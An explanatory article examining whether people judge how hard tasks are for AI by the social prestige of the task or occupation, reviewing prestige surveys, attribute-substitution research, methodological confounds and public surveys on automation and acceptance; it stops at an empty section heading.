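# Do people judge what AI can do by the status of the task?

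## What does it mean to judge AI by a task's status?

Most people with an opinion about which tasks artificial intelligence (AI) systems do well or badly have never studied the systems, so they have to guess. The status heuristic is the hypothesis that they guess from a task's status (or prestige), meaning how much their society respects the task or the occupation it belongs to. Under this hypothesis, people assume that tasks done by those they look up to are hard for AI.

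Suppose someone expects AI to clean hotel rooms before it can review contracts, because cleaning has lower status than law. This person is judging the tasks by their status rather than by what a machine would have to do. A contract is text, which language models take in directly and learn from in huge amounts. Cleaning a hotel room requires a robot that can find a sock under a duvet, tell rubbish from a guest's belongings and get a fitted sheet over the corner of a mattress. Language models already mark up contracts, while robots are much further from cleaning an unfamiliar room unaided, so the expected order is backwards. Psychologists call this kind of mistake attribute substitution, which means answering an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing.

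Very little research addresses this hypothesis by name. The closest to a direct test is a preprint, *Predicting the Future of Work*, in which 4,388 people assessed 542 occupations. Prestige was a "key but often misleading predictor" of lay beliefs about job automation. Whether machines will take over whole jobs is a slightly different question from whether they can do particular tasks.

### How researchers measure status

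Sociologists have been ranking occupations for about a century, and in the US they usually do it by asking people to sort cards with job titles on them. *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey* (Smith and Son, 2014) describes the most recent large round. Interviewers gave each of 1,001 US adults 90 cards and asked them to place each job on a ladder of nine boxes, from 1 at the bottom to 9 at the top, according to its "social standing". Everyone rated the same twenty titles and the rest varied, so the survey covered 860 titles in all. Surgeons averaged 7.7, lawyers 6.4, hotel chambermaids 2.8 and street-corner drug dealers 1.9.

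Researchers usually convert these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 by subtracting 1 and multiplying by 12.5, which puts surgeons at about 84 and chambermaids at 22.5. Hout, Smith and Marsden (2015), in *Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes*, found that 48 percent of occupations are within ten points of the average on that scale. Many pairs of jobs therefore differ very little in status, so if people use status as a heuristic for judging AI, the effect should show mostly at the extremes.

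Prestige ratings also depend on how the question is worded. Henss (2025), in *A Somewhat Different Perspective on Occupational Prestige Ratings*, cites a 2024 German survey in which garbage collectors scored 70 percent, level with judges and ahead of university professors, at 64. Henss argues that people who give their personal opinion of a job mix in its value to society and their wish to look fair-minded, so it is better to ask them how the public regards it. Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands (2024), in *Assessing Occupations Through Artificial Intelligence*, used British ratings of 576 job titles in which one group of people scored prestige and a different group scored social value. The status heuristic is about prestige, which means how much people look up to those who do a job rather than how grateful they are for the work.

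People in different countries rank occupations by prestige in much the same order. In 1977 the sociologist Donald Treiman compiled 85 studies from 60 societies, covering 509 occupations. Henss reports that the average correlation between any two countries was about .80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Treiman dropped five countries whose surveys had measured something other than prestige and used the rest to build the Standard International Occupational Prestige Scale. Scores run from 12 for shoe shiners to 78 for physicians and university teachers, and Treiman warned against interpreting differences of less than six points.

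Occupational prestige ratings are also similar across decades. American ratings from 1947 and 1963 correlate at .99, and those from 1964 and 1989 at .97. In *The stability of longitudinal and cross-sectional occupational prestige rankings*, Fossum and Moore had undergraduates rank occupations, and the result still correlated at .88 with a study from 1925. Sociologists call this stability the "Treiman constant". The exceptions are mostly political. In Poland, for example, government ministers went from the top of the ranking to the bottom after communism fell.

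All those figures compare averages, and individuals agree much less. Treiman put the typical correlation between two raters at .60. In the American survey of 1989 it was .40, and in Polish surveys of the 2000s only about .20. If people use the status heuristic, they apply their own sense of which jobs rank higher, so comparing one person's guesses about AI with the national prestige scores will probably miss part of the effect. Asking the same person for both guesses about AI and prestige ratings would fix that, but it might suggest to them that the two are connected. The British team used separate groups for this reason.

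An occupation's prestige goes mainly with its workers' schooling and pay. Hout and colleagues found that the share of workers with at least some college education and the share earning $45,000 or more together explained about 70 percent of the variation in prestige across 539 occupational categories, with roughly equal weight on each. The racial and gender make-up of the occupation explained no detectable further variation. *Upgrading or Polarizing?* (Ulfsdotter Eriksson, Berglund and Nordlander, 2022) lists income, education, skills and power, drawing on the sociological literature. According to Treiman's theory, once people divide up work, some jobs come with more knowledge, more control over resources and more authority over others. Those advantages bring power and privilege, which in turn bring esteem. The theory holds that prestige rankings are similar everywhere because similar jobs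 have similar requirements everywhere.

This makes the status heuristic hard to test, because the schooling a job requires is also a common measure of how hard the job is for people. A correlation between a job's prestige and people's guesses about AI could come from the job's status or from its difficulty.

Another problem is that nearly all of these ratings are of occupations, such as lawyer, rather than tasks, such as checking an indemnity clause. Researchers can give a task the score of the job it belongs to, but that is crude because surgeons also fill in forms, and contracts are read by both lawyers, who score 6.4, and paralegals, who score 5.1. People do seem to make finer distinctions when a survey lets them. Henss describes an experiment within the 1989 American survey in which professors of mathematics scored 78 out of 100 and professors of drama 62, which surprised the researchers,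 who had expected professors in different subjects to score about the same.

Surveys of single tasks exist, but they measure things other than status. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) surveyed 202 workers, who rated 171 computer-based tasks from 22 occupations on how pointless the tasks were and whether they would like to see them automated. The pointlessness ratings can't stand in for status, because a pointless task can still be prestigious.

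### Status, human difficulty and AI difficulty

Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people, which researchers can measure by failure rate, time taken or training needed. AI difficulty is how hard the task is for AI systems at a given date, measured by their success rate or by when they first succeeded. The definition includes a date because AI difficulty can fall a lot in a year, while human difficulty and status barely change.

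The status scores in the table come from Smith and Son. The difficulty entries are rough judgements, and the one for childcare depends heavily on what counts as doing it well.

| Task | Status (nearest job title, 1 to 9) | Human difficulty | AI difficulty, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic with long numbers | Middling: bookkeeper 4.6 | High: most people need paper | Very low: a pocket calculator is enough |
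| Chess at master level | High by reputation, but not a job on the list | High: years of practice | Very low: a computer beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Childcare | Mixed: nursery school teacher 5.3, babysitter 4.2, day care aide 3.6 | Low to moderate: most parents learn as they go | High: physical work with an unpredictable child |
| Hotel cleaning | Low: chambermaid 2.8 | Low: tiring, but quick to learn | High: every room has a different mess |
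| Contract review | Fairly high: lawyer 6.4, paralegal 5.1 | High: usually years of training | Fairly low: the work is reading and writing |

Chess and arithmetic are common examples of Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for computers, and vice versa.

Comparing hotel cleaning with contract review illustrates the status heuristic but tests it poorly, because contract review has higher status and is also harder for people. Someone who thinks contract review must be hard for a computer because law takes years to learn will rank the two tasks in the same order as someone who is impressed by lawyers. The first person is using human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for AI, and may not be considering status at all.

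Mental arithmetic separates difficulty from status, since it is hard for people but carries little prestige. But everyone has used a calculator, so nobody needs a heuristic to judge whether a machine can do it. A more useful test would compare similar work done under job titles of different status. Nursery school teachers and day care aides both spend the day looking after small children, but they are 1.7 points apart on the ladder. If people think the same work is harder for AI when it belongs to the teacher, that would suggest they are judging by status, although teachers' additional training could also explain the difference.

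Status is also different from how much abstract thought a job takes. Registered nurses score 6.5 on the American ladder and mathematicians 6.2, a gap too small to count given how few people rated each title. Someone who judged strictly by status would therefore expect nursing and mathematics to be about equally hard for AI, while someone who thought AI had more trouble with abstract thought would expect mathematics to be much harder.

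### Capability, automation and acceptance

Surveys about AI and work ask at least three different questions: whether AI can do a task (capability), whether it will replace people at it (automation), and whether people think it should (acceptance). People often quote the answer to one as if it answered another. The status heuristic, as defined here, is a claim about capability.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed AI researchers about when it would be feasible for unaided machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", leaving aside cases such as jury service where being human is the point. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Another question, about when all occupations would become fully automatable, produced a date of 2116. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting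 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the later date as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which makes the 69-year gap between the two answers look like slow adoption.

It is easy to make the same mistake with indices of what software can do. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment with German employers, used an index that scores tax clerks at 100 percent because software exists for virtually all of their core tasks. That score does not mean that all tax clerks are about to lose their jobs, since adoption also depends, as the study notes, on regulation, organisational change and demand. But the employers saw the scores under a heading about the "automation rate", and some may well have taken them for a forecast.

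Whether people expect a job to be automated does not by itself show whether they think a machine could do it. When Pew Research Center (2016) polled Americans, two-thirds expected robots and computers to do much of the work now done by humans within 50 years, but most workers expected their own job to survive in its current form. Those workers may have thought that machines could never do their work, that their employer would not bother to automate it, or that customers would object.

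Acceptance is the easiest of the three to mistake for a belief about capability. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about a range of 940 occupations, first with AI as it stood and then with an imagined AI that outperformed people at lower cost. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, support for automation rose from 30 percent of occupations to 58 percent. So a good part of the resistance was doubt about what AI could do, but people still refused to hand over the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists however good the AI became. A respondent who says that AI will never replace childcare workers may be predicting what robots will be able to do or saying what children deserve, and researchers can tell which only by holding performance fixed in the question, as Friis and Riley did.

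Workers' comments also mix doubts about what AI can do with other concerns. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 28 percent of the workers surveyed voiced fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45 percent did not trust its accuracy, capability or reliability, 23 percent feared for their jobs, and 16 percent disliked its lack of human qualities.

The status heuristic is about which tasks people expect to be harder for AI, so a test needs separate answers for separate tasks. Even a well-worded capability question may not provide them. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) asked the Swedish public whether AI development would lead to machines that "can perform all types of jobs as well as humans". That question is clearly about capability, but it asks about all jobs together.

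### Errors in two directions

The hypothesis predicts that, among tasks people find equally hard, they will guess that the higher-status ones are harder for AI. If status closely tracked AI difficulty, relying on it would be a sensible shortcut. Where it doesn't, people should overestimate how hard prestigious tasks are for AI and underestimate how hard low-status ones are.

An explanation like status is needed when the same person underestimates AI at reviewing contracts and overestimates it at cleaning hotel rooms, so that they expect it to manage the cleaning first. Either error alone can come from a general view of AI. Someone who doubts that AI can do much will be wrong about contract review but right about hotel rooms, while someone who expects robots to do everything by next year will be right about contract review but wrong about hotel rooms. Neither needs to have considered how much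 people respect lawyers or hotel cleaners.

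## How could status stand in for difficulty in someone's mind?

The status heuristic only requires that a job's standing comes to mind before anything about machines does, and that people answer from it without noticing. They don't have to believe that computers struggle with a task because people respect it, and hardly anyone would say so if asked. *Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) sets out a general model of how this happens, in which people trying to judge one thing, the target attribute, judge another instead, the heuristic attribute. As *An indirect debiasing method* (Lee, 2019) summarises the model, people make this swap when the target attribute is hard to bring to mind, the heuristic attribute comes to mind easily, and their slower, deliberate reasoning fails to reject the swap.

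*Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2002) gives the example of someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. Most people don't know the figure, so they may answer based on how easily they can think of couples who split up quickly. They understand the question but don't notice that they have answered a different one.

### The Tom W. study

The standard method for showing substitution in an experiment is older than the theory. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) wrote a sketch of an imaginary graduate student called Tom W., who was intelligent but not very creative, liked order, made corny puns and had little feeling for other people. They asked three groups different questions. One group of 69 people, who never saw the sketch, estimated the percentage of American first-year graduate students in each of nine fields. Another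 65 people read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. The third group, 114 psychology graduate students, read the sketch and were told that a psychologist had based it on personality tests from Tom's last year of high school. They then ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each one.

| Field | Estimated share of students | Similarity to Tom (average rank, 1 is most similar) | Likelihood (average rank, 1 is most likely) |
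|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Across all nine fields, judged likelihood correlated with similarity at .97 and with the estimated share of students at −.65. More than 95 percent of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, which had about three times as many students. They thought this even though they didn't trust the sketch. Their median estimate was that predictions from tests of that kind would be right 23 percent of the time.

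People had some idea how big the fields were. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a student called Don and gave no description, the rankings followed the size of the fields, with a correlation of .74. In another experiment, one group of subjects knew that 30 of 100 men were engineers and the rest lawyers, while a second group knew that 70 were engineers. Both groups read that one of the men, Dick, was 30, married, childless, able and well liked, which has no bearing on his profession. The median answer in each group was a 50 percent chance that Dick was an engineer. But when asked about a man picked at random, with no description, the first group answered 30 percent and the second 70. Subjects used the proportions when they had nothing else to go on, and ignored them when they had a description, even a useless one.

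Not every description has this effect. In a related problem, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Many rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "bank teller", though it can't be. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated a later version of this experiment with 1,032 people and found the error again for Linda but not for a second character, James.

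An AI version of the Tom W. study would have one group rate the status of tasks, a second rate how hard people find them, and a third guess how hard they are for AI. Kahneman and Tversky wrote their sketch to make Tom resemble students in the smaller fields, so judging by similarity gave a different answer from judging by field size. An AI study would likewise need tasks that rank differently on status than on human difficulty. Contract review and hotel cleaning would not work because they rank the same way on both.

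### Does AI difficulty meet the conditions?

People can't easily call to mind how hard most tasks are for AI. To know how well AI reviews contracts, someone would need recent test results, or at least a rough idea of how the systems learn. Arithmetic and route-finding are exceptions, because nearly everyone has seen a machine do them. People who have had a chatbot explain their tenancy agreement can also draw on that memory instead of guessing. So if people are substituting status for difficulty, the effect should be strongest for tasks they have never seen AI attempt, and it should fade as they use AI more.

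Status probably comes to mind easily, though the evidence is indirect. Kahneman notes that mentioning a familiar social category makes the traits in its stereotype easier to recall, and the job titles that fill surveys about AI and work may bring status to mind in the same way. People across countries and decades largely agree about which jobs are prestigious, but that doesn't show that they judge prestige quickly. Kahneman lists some properties that people register automatically, including size, similarity and whether something is good or bad. Status is not among them, although he doesn't claim the list is complete. Researchers could test this by having people rate the prestige of jobs, and guess how well AI could do them, while holding several digits in memory. According to Kahneman, this kind of load disrupts effortful judgements much more than easy ones, so if status comes to mind easily,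 the load should disrupt prestige ratings less than guesses about AI.

The substitution model implies that people will answer an easier question about AI, but not that the easier question is about status. Plenty of other things also come to mind easily. A person who sees the word "surgeon" might think of how hard they would find surgery, or have a warm feeling about surgeons. Kahneman describes a study of 37 public causes in which people judged how important each cause was, how much political support it deserved, how much they would donate and how satisfying it would be to donate. The four rankings were very similar, apparently because people answered all of the questions from the same gut reaction.

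Deliberate reasoning often fails to correct a quick answer, even when the answer is easy to check. Frederick asked students about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Half of the 93 Princeton students and 56 percent of the 293 at Michigan got the price of the ball wrong. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. The students could have caught the mistake with one subtraction. Someone who doubts their guess about lawyers and AI has no such check, so they are even less likely to correct it.

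Lee tried to reduce substitution by making the target attribute easier to think of. Eighty-four business students, hoping to draw a red jelly bean, chose between a tray with 1 red bean in 10 and a tray with 9 in 100. Of those who had first seen words such as "probability" and "ratio" flash up for a fiftieth of a second, 24 percent picked the worse tray, compared with 45 percent of the others. In a later experiment with a different problem, the words did not help people who were busy remembering a nine-digit number. The samples were small and the first result only just reached significance (p = .039), so this is weak evidence. Researchers could still apply the same idea to AI by asking some people to list what a machine would have to do before they guess how hard the task is for it. If that shrank the gap in difficulty ratings between prestigious and humble tasks, people had probably been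 substituting something else for difficulty.

### From a respected job to a clever worker

Status has to seem relevant to how hard a task is for AI, or people would notice that they were judging one instead of the other. The obvious connection is intelligence. Someone may assume that respected jobs go to clever people, that the work must therefore take intelligence, and that the tasks that take the most intelligence for people will be the hardest for AI.

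There is good evidence that people assume those with high status are clever. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues proposed that people infer a social group's competence from its status. They had 73 students and 38 other adults rate 23 groups, including rich people, housewives, blue-collar workers and house cleaners. Across the groups, average ratings of status and competence correlated at .98 among the students and .97 among the other adults.

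Correlations that high come partly from averaging, because one rater's odd opinions cancel out another's. When Fiske and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each person and then averaged the results, they still got strong correlations of .83 for students and .64 for the rest. They suggested that people may infer a group's ability from its position in society, or may want to believe that everyone gets what they deserve. The link also appears outside the United States. *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China* (2021) reports a correlation of .81.

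Most of those groups were not occupations, and competence is broader than intelligence. Varnum (2013), in *What Are Lay Theories of Social Class?*, tests more directly whether people associate high-status jobs with intelligence. In one study, 114 Americans rated the average lawyer, professor, doctor and banker, and the average factory worker, firefighter, taxi driver and construction worker, on eight characteristics. They rated the high-status group higher on IQ, and this was the clearest of the eight differences. The F statistic, which compares the gap between the groups with the scatter in people's answers, was 345 for IQ and 119 for individualism, the next highest. Raters also thought the high-status workers were healthier and happier, so the IQ result may partly reflect a general tendency to assume good things about successful people.

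People are right to see a connection between social class and intelligence. In another of Varnum's studies, 100 people guessed the correlation between the two, and their average guess of .30 was, if anything, too low. Varnum compared it with a published figure of .55, which is strictly the correlation between IQ and years of education.

None of this is about machines, though. A clever worker may spend much of the day on work that doesn't require cleverness, and a task that requires cleverness from a person may need very little computing. Fiske and Varnum's results make it plausible that a job title could affect people's guesses about AI, but the remaining steps, the last of which is human projection, need their own evidence.

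### Why a raw correlation proves little

Human difficulty alone could make people's guesses about AI line up with status, even if nobody gave status a thought. Here is an example with invented numbers. Across a set of tasks, status and human difficulty correlate at 0.7, which is plausible given how closely prestige follows schooling. People forecast AI difficulty only by thinking about how hard the task is for humans, and their forecasts correlate with human difficulty at 0.6. Status has no influence of its own, so its correlation with the forecasts is the product of the two:

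0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

A correlation of 0.42 would look like decent support for the status heuristic, and here it would mean nothing of the kind. The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which measures how far two things go together once the part that each shares with a third is taken out. If S is status, H is human difficulty and F is the forecast, the partial correlation between status and forecasts is

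(r_SF − r_SH × r_HF) ÷ √((1 − r_SH²)(1 − r_HF²))

The numerator is 0.42 − 0.7 × 0.6, which is zero, so status has no correlation with forecasts after allowing for human difficulty. Human difficulty still correlates with forecasts at about 0.47 after allowing for status. In this example the partial correlations give the right answer.

They do so only because the example assumes a perfect measure of human difficulty. Real studies use stand-ins such as years of schooling. If the stand-in correlates with true human difficulty at 0.8 and its errors are random, its correlation with status falls to 0.56 and its correlation with forecasts to 0.48, while status still correlates with forecasts at 0.42. The partial correlation for status is then about 0.21, even though status has no influence on the forecasts. With several hundred occupations, that would be statistically significant by any ordinary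 test. So a small partial correlation for status is weak evidence unless the researchers measured human difficulty very well.

A study can also control for too much. If people infer intelligence from status, and difficulty for AI from intelligence, then holding perceived intelligence constant will make the effect of status disappear even though people are judging by status. Controlling for ratings of human difficulty could do the same, if people rate law as hard partly because they look up to lawyers. An objective measure of difficulty, such as failure rates or training time, is therefore safer.

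People can also produce a misleading correlation by copying those they admire. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001) that humans grant prestige to skilled people in order to stay close to them and learn from them. This differs from the status heuristic because it depends on the status of the person giving an opinion, whatever the status of the task. For example, someone might think AI will never clean hotel rooms, a low-status task, because a Nobel laureate said so.

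Eminent lawyers and doctors write newspaper columns about why machines can't do their work, and hotel cleaners rarely get the chance. Readers who believe what they read will come to think that high-status work is safe, without having judged any task by its status. In survey data, they could look the same as people who do judge tasks by status.

### What would count as evidence

The cleanest test is to change a task's status without changing the task. Researchers could describe an invented job in detail, tell half of the participants that it is among the most admired in its country and the other half that people look down on it, and ask both groups how well AI could do it. Because the job is invented, participants won't have read about it elsewhere. Both groups see the same description, so they should think the job is equally hard for a person. It would still be worth asking them, since people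 may assume that an admired job is harder than it sounds. Swapping real job titles is easier but worse, because "paralegal" and "lawyer" suggest different work as well as different status.

A study also has to ask people what AI can do, because they might reasonably expect a prestigious profession to keep its jobs by lobbying for licensing rules, whatever AI's abilities. An experiment in *Predicting the Future of Work* varied the prestige of an industry but asked about automation, so its results could partly reflect that expectation.

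The order of survey questions can greatly affect how closely the answers are related. Kahneman describes a survey that asked students how happy they were with life and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation was .66 when the dating question came first. A survey that asks about a task's prestige before asking whether AI can do it could therefore create the effect it is meant to measure.

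When an experiment isn't possible, partial correlations can help if there is a good measure of human difficulty and, preferably, if separate groups rate status and forecast AI. They are most useful for ruling the heuristic out. If status doesn't help predict the forecasts after controlling for an objective measure of human difficulty, the heuristic can explain little about them.

The other kind of evidence comes from comparing forecasts with what happened. Researchers can check whether, among tasks that are equally hard for humans, the errors run in the two directions the heuristic predicts. One advantage of this method is that they can use old predictions from people who didn't know anyone would study them.

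Forecasting errors are easy to misread because they can follow status even when the forecaster ignored it. Suppose a forecaster gives 2030 as the date for every task, and AI turns out to manage contract review before then and hotel cleaning long after. The forecaster was too pessimistic about the high-status task and too optimistic about the low-status one, despite giving both the same date. Errors count in favour of the heuristic only if the forecasts were also later for higher-status tasks. Even then, they show only that people relied on status or on something that goes with it, so they are most convincing alongside an experiment.

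### When status would be a sensible guide

Whether the status heuristic is a mistake may depend on where people use it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long objected to treating mental shortcuts as blunders. His view, known as ecological rationality, is that a rule of thumb is good or bad only in relation to the environment where people use it. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two foreign cities will usually be right to guess that it is the bigger one, and may do as well as someone who weighs many more facts.

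Whether status is a good shortcut depends on its cue validity, meaning how well it predicts AI difficulty. One simple measure takes all pairs of tasks that differ in both status and AI difficulty, and counts the share in which the higher-status task is harder for AI. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means people would do better to guess the opposite. For example, mental arithmetic, contract review and hotel cleaning make three pairs. Status correctly predicts that contract review is harder for AI than arithmetic, but wrongly predicts that both are harder than hotel cleaning, so its validity is one third. This is only an illustration, because these tasks were chosen as ones whose difficulty status predicts poorly.

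How well a task's status predicts its difficulty for machines can also change with the technology. People who grew up with dishwashers and assembly-line robots had some reason to associate machines with low-status work. A rule learned from those machines could fail badly with language models, which process text more easily than they do physical tasks such as folding sheets.

This is close to how Kahneman and Tversky first explained heuristics. Distant mountains look blurred, so blur is a good cue to distance, but people who rely on it will overestimate distances in fog and underestimate them on very clear days. *Precise/not precise (PNP)* traces the comparison to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose work on how people perceive distance Kahneman and Tversky set out to extend to intuitive thinking. The two camps have more in common than their arguments suggest, because both accept that a cue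 can work well in one setting and badly in another.

If people use status as a considered guess, they should drop it once they learn that it predicts AI difficulty poorly. But if they substitute status for difficulty without noticing, telling them this may make little difference, because they don't think they are using status. Similarly, Kahneman points out that people who judge distance by how clearly they see an object know when the day is hazy, but mostly fail to allow for it.

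## Do people expect prestigious jobs to be safer from automation?

People probably do expect prestigious jobs to be safer from automation, but the evidence is thin and the effect doesn't look large. The main source is a preprint, *Predicting the Future of Work*, which found that prestige was a key but often misleading predictor of lay beliefs about automation. "Misleading" presumably means compared with expert opinion. Laypeople agreed with experts about some occupations but not others, and experts can be wrong too.

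That finding is a correlation, so people may be responding to the schooling and pay that go with prestige. The causation could also be reversed, with jobs losing prestige because people think a machine can do them.

There is some evidence that AI involvement lowers a job's status. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Work*, had 62 Chinese students rate the status of ten jobs, first without AI and then with AI involved in 25, 50 or 75 percent of the work. At 50 percent and above, less routine jobs, such as lawyer and financial analyst, lost status, while more routine ones, such as bank teller, changed less. The students rated the same jobs repeatedly with only the AI share changing, which probably encouraged them to change their answers. Even so, the shifts were only about 15 percent, and the less routine jobs still ranked higher. Prestige rankings have also barely changed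 in decades, through several waves of automation, so automation's effect on prestige is unlikely to explain much of the link between a job's prestige and how safe people expect it to be.

### The same job at a law firm and a fast-food chain

The preprint's supplementary experiment deals with both problems by changing the prestige of a job's surroundings while keeping its pay and education the same. The researchers asked 150 people to imagine giving career advice to a younger relative in middle school. Each participant read two side-by-side postings for the same job (auditor, budget analyst, or storage and distribution manager). The two postings had the same company size, salary, and amount of routine work.

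One job was in an industry that people in a pre-test had rated as prestigious (museums, corporate law firms, or golf and country clubs), and the other was in an industry they had rated low (prisons, waste treatment, or fast-food chains). Participants rated how likely each job was to be automated in the next 10 to 15 years, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

People rated the risk of automation at 4.11 on average for the job in the prestigious industry and 4.69 for the other. A gap that size would rarely arise by chance (F(1,149) = 13.04, p < .001), but it is only 0.58 of a point, or about 0.29 standard deviations of the difference between each person's two ratings. If those differences followed a bell curve, roughly six people in ten would have rated the low-prestige job as more at risk, and four in ten the opposite.

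The study's design may have contributed to even this modest result. Participants saw two nearly identical jobs side by side and had to rate both. Giving the same rating twice may have felt like missing the point, so some people probably looked for a reason to answer differently. That could inflate the gap, though it doesn't explain why more of them decided that the prestigious job was safer. The career-advice story may also have made participants think about which jobs are respectable. Showing each person only one posting, with no story, would better test whether prestige comes to mind unprompted.

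Industry could also be a good reason to expect more automation. A fast-food chain has thousands of similar branches, so software that schedules deliveries for one can do it for all of them. A museum's stores are full of unusual objects that could be damaged if a robot dropped them. Participants read in the postings that the two jobs were equally routine, but they may not have believed it. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on which job or industry people saw. However, with 150 people spread over three jobs and several industries, only a very large difference would have shown up.

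The worst problem is that the write-up of a pre-test is inconsistent. The researchers were worried about a halo effect, in which people who like the sound of a job think well of everything about it, including its future. So they tried to make the prestigious job less appealing by giving it a longer commute (50 minutes against 20) and a smaller annual pay rise. According to the write-up, people did find the prestigious job less attractive, but its average attractiveness score was 4.66, against 3.3 for the other job. The pay rises are given as "4.3% vs. 4.1%", which means the prestigious job had the bigger rise if the order is the same as for the commutes. The write-up also mentions 180 participants, but its statistics imply about 90.

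These may be slips, such as a scale on which low numbers meant attractive, but it matters which version is right. If the prestigious job was more attractive, people may have predicted a better future for it because they liked it more. If it was less attractive, this halo effect would have worked against the result, which makes the result more convincing.

The question was also about automation rather than capability, and the survey defined automation as humans no longer performing the job. The reported gap could arise simply because respondents thought a corporate law firm would be more willing than a prison to pay for a human auditor.

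The supplement also contains interviews about career guidance, mostly in Rotterdam South, a poor part of the Dutch city. One interviewee said that parents there want their children to become lawyers, doctors or accountants and look down on harbour work, which they still see as the dirty, tough work it was in the 1960s. Much of that work is now automated, and the remaining jobs require a good education. Others described students crowding into business courses that lead to few jobs. The interviews are decent anecdotal evidence that prestige affects career choices, but nobody quoted describes a parent who believed that machines can't do prestigious work.

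### Which jobs the public expects to shrink

People's ranking of threatened jobs only partly matches the jobs' status. If they judged mainly by status, they would rank the least respected jobs as most threatened and the most respected as least. In 2024, Pew Research Center asked the US public and a sample of AI experts whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in various occupations over the next 20 years. The table combines figures from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) and Entrepreneur's *These 3 Professions Are Most Likely to Vanish*.

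| Occupation | Public expecting fewer jobs | AI experts expecting fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Factory workers | 67% | 60% |
| Journalists | 59% | Nearly 60% |
| Software engineers | 48% | Nearly half |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |

Fewer than half of each group expected losses for lawyers, doctors, teachers, musicians or mental health therapists. The status heuristic correctly predicts the contrast between cashiers and doctors, and the public's extra pessimism about factory workers. But it fails badly for truck drivers. Truck driving carries much less prestige than journalism or software engineering, yet the public thought it was the safest of the three. The public was also only about half as likely as the experts to expect losses for truck drivers, although people judging by status should have been more pessimistic than the experts.

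Perhaps people hear "AI" and think of a chatbot, which can write an article but can't drive a lorry. Or they may doubt that anyone will allow a driverless 40-tonne lorry on the motorway. In either case, their answer was based mostly on something other than status.

People also differ in how much automation they expect overall, which is separate from their views about status. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that, on average, non-experts judged 36.5 of 70 occupations to be at risk of automation in the next two decades, more than experts in AI and robotics did. Respondents who expected very capable machines sooner tended to judge more occupations to be at risk.

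A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that people work out which jobs will disappear from what they think AI will be able to do. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Menon and Zhang gave 2,440 US adults different timelines for advanced AI, and the timelines barely changed their beliefs about the risk of automation. Participants may not have believed the timelines. But the result would also fit if people judged jobs by a general impression, whether of status or something else, and gave little thought to what AI could do.

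### Jobs people don't want to hand over

Surveys of acceptance often seem to strongly support the status heuristic. In *Where in society will AI agents fit?*, Novozhilova, Mays and colleagues (2023) asked 1,005 US adults in September 2022 what they thought of AI replacing people in several respected roles. Most disliked the idea for every role, but they were more open to an AI hiring manager or journalist than to an AI religious leader or trial judge. The researchers note that this pattern matches the roles' order on a socioeconomic index of occupations.

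People thought an AI judge was a slightly worse idea than an AI spiritual adviser. The researchers had expected the reverse, because people tend to see machines as rational and objective. Status could explain the result if people especially dislike putting machines in high positions. The stakes could also explain it, since a judge can send someone to prison, while anyone can ignore a spiritual adviser. Neither explanation depends on what people believe AI can do. Someone could think that AI would apply the law more consistently than any human and still find it intolerable for a machine to pass sentence.

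The stakes of the work look more important when a survey covers more roles. In spring 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 1,150 US adults rated how comfortable they would be with AI managing eleven areas of work, on a scale from 1 to 5. They were least comfortable with therapy, surgical teams and air traffic control, and most comfortable with supermarkets, sewage plants and personal assistance. This order resembles a prestige ranking, but people were slightly less comfortable with AI running a construction site than with AI running a news desk or investing in stocks, a difference that physical danger explains more easily than prestige.

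The same survey asked about a human resources manager's decisions. People were most comfortable with AI drawing up work schedules, less comfortable with it setting pay or hiring, and least comfortable with it firing people. These tasks all belong to the same occupation, so its prestige can't explain the differences. How badly a decision can hurt someone seems a better explanation.

Friis and Riley's survey comes closest to separating doubts about what AI can do from principle-based objections, as its abstract calls them (quoted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?*, 2026). Those objections don't seem to depend on a job's prestige. If they did, surgeons and judges should be the clearest cases, but the jobs that the Harvard Business School AI Institute picks out include childcare, which is not a prestigious profession.

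Acceptance data can therefore overstate or understate how much people judge AI's ability by a job's prestige. People refuse AI in some prestigious jobs because the stakes are high and in some low-status jobs because the work involves care, but the data will make it look as though they think AI can't do those jobs.

### Everyone else's job

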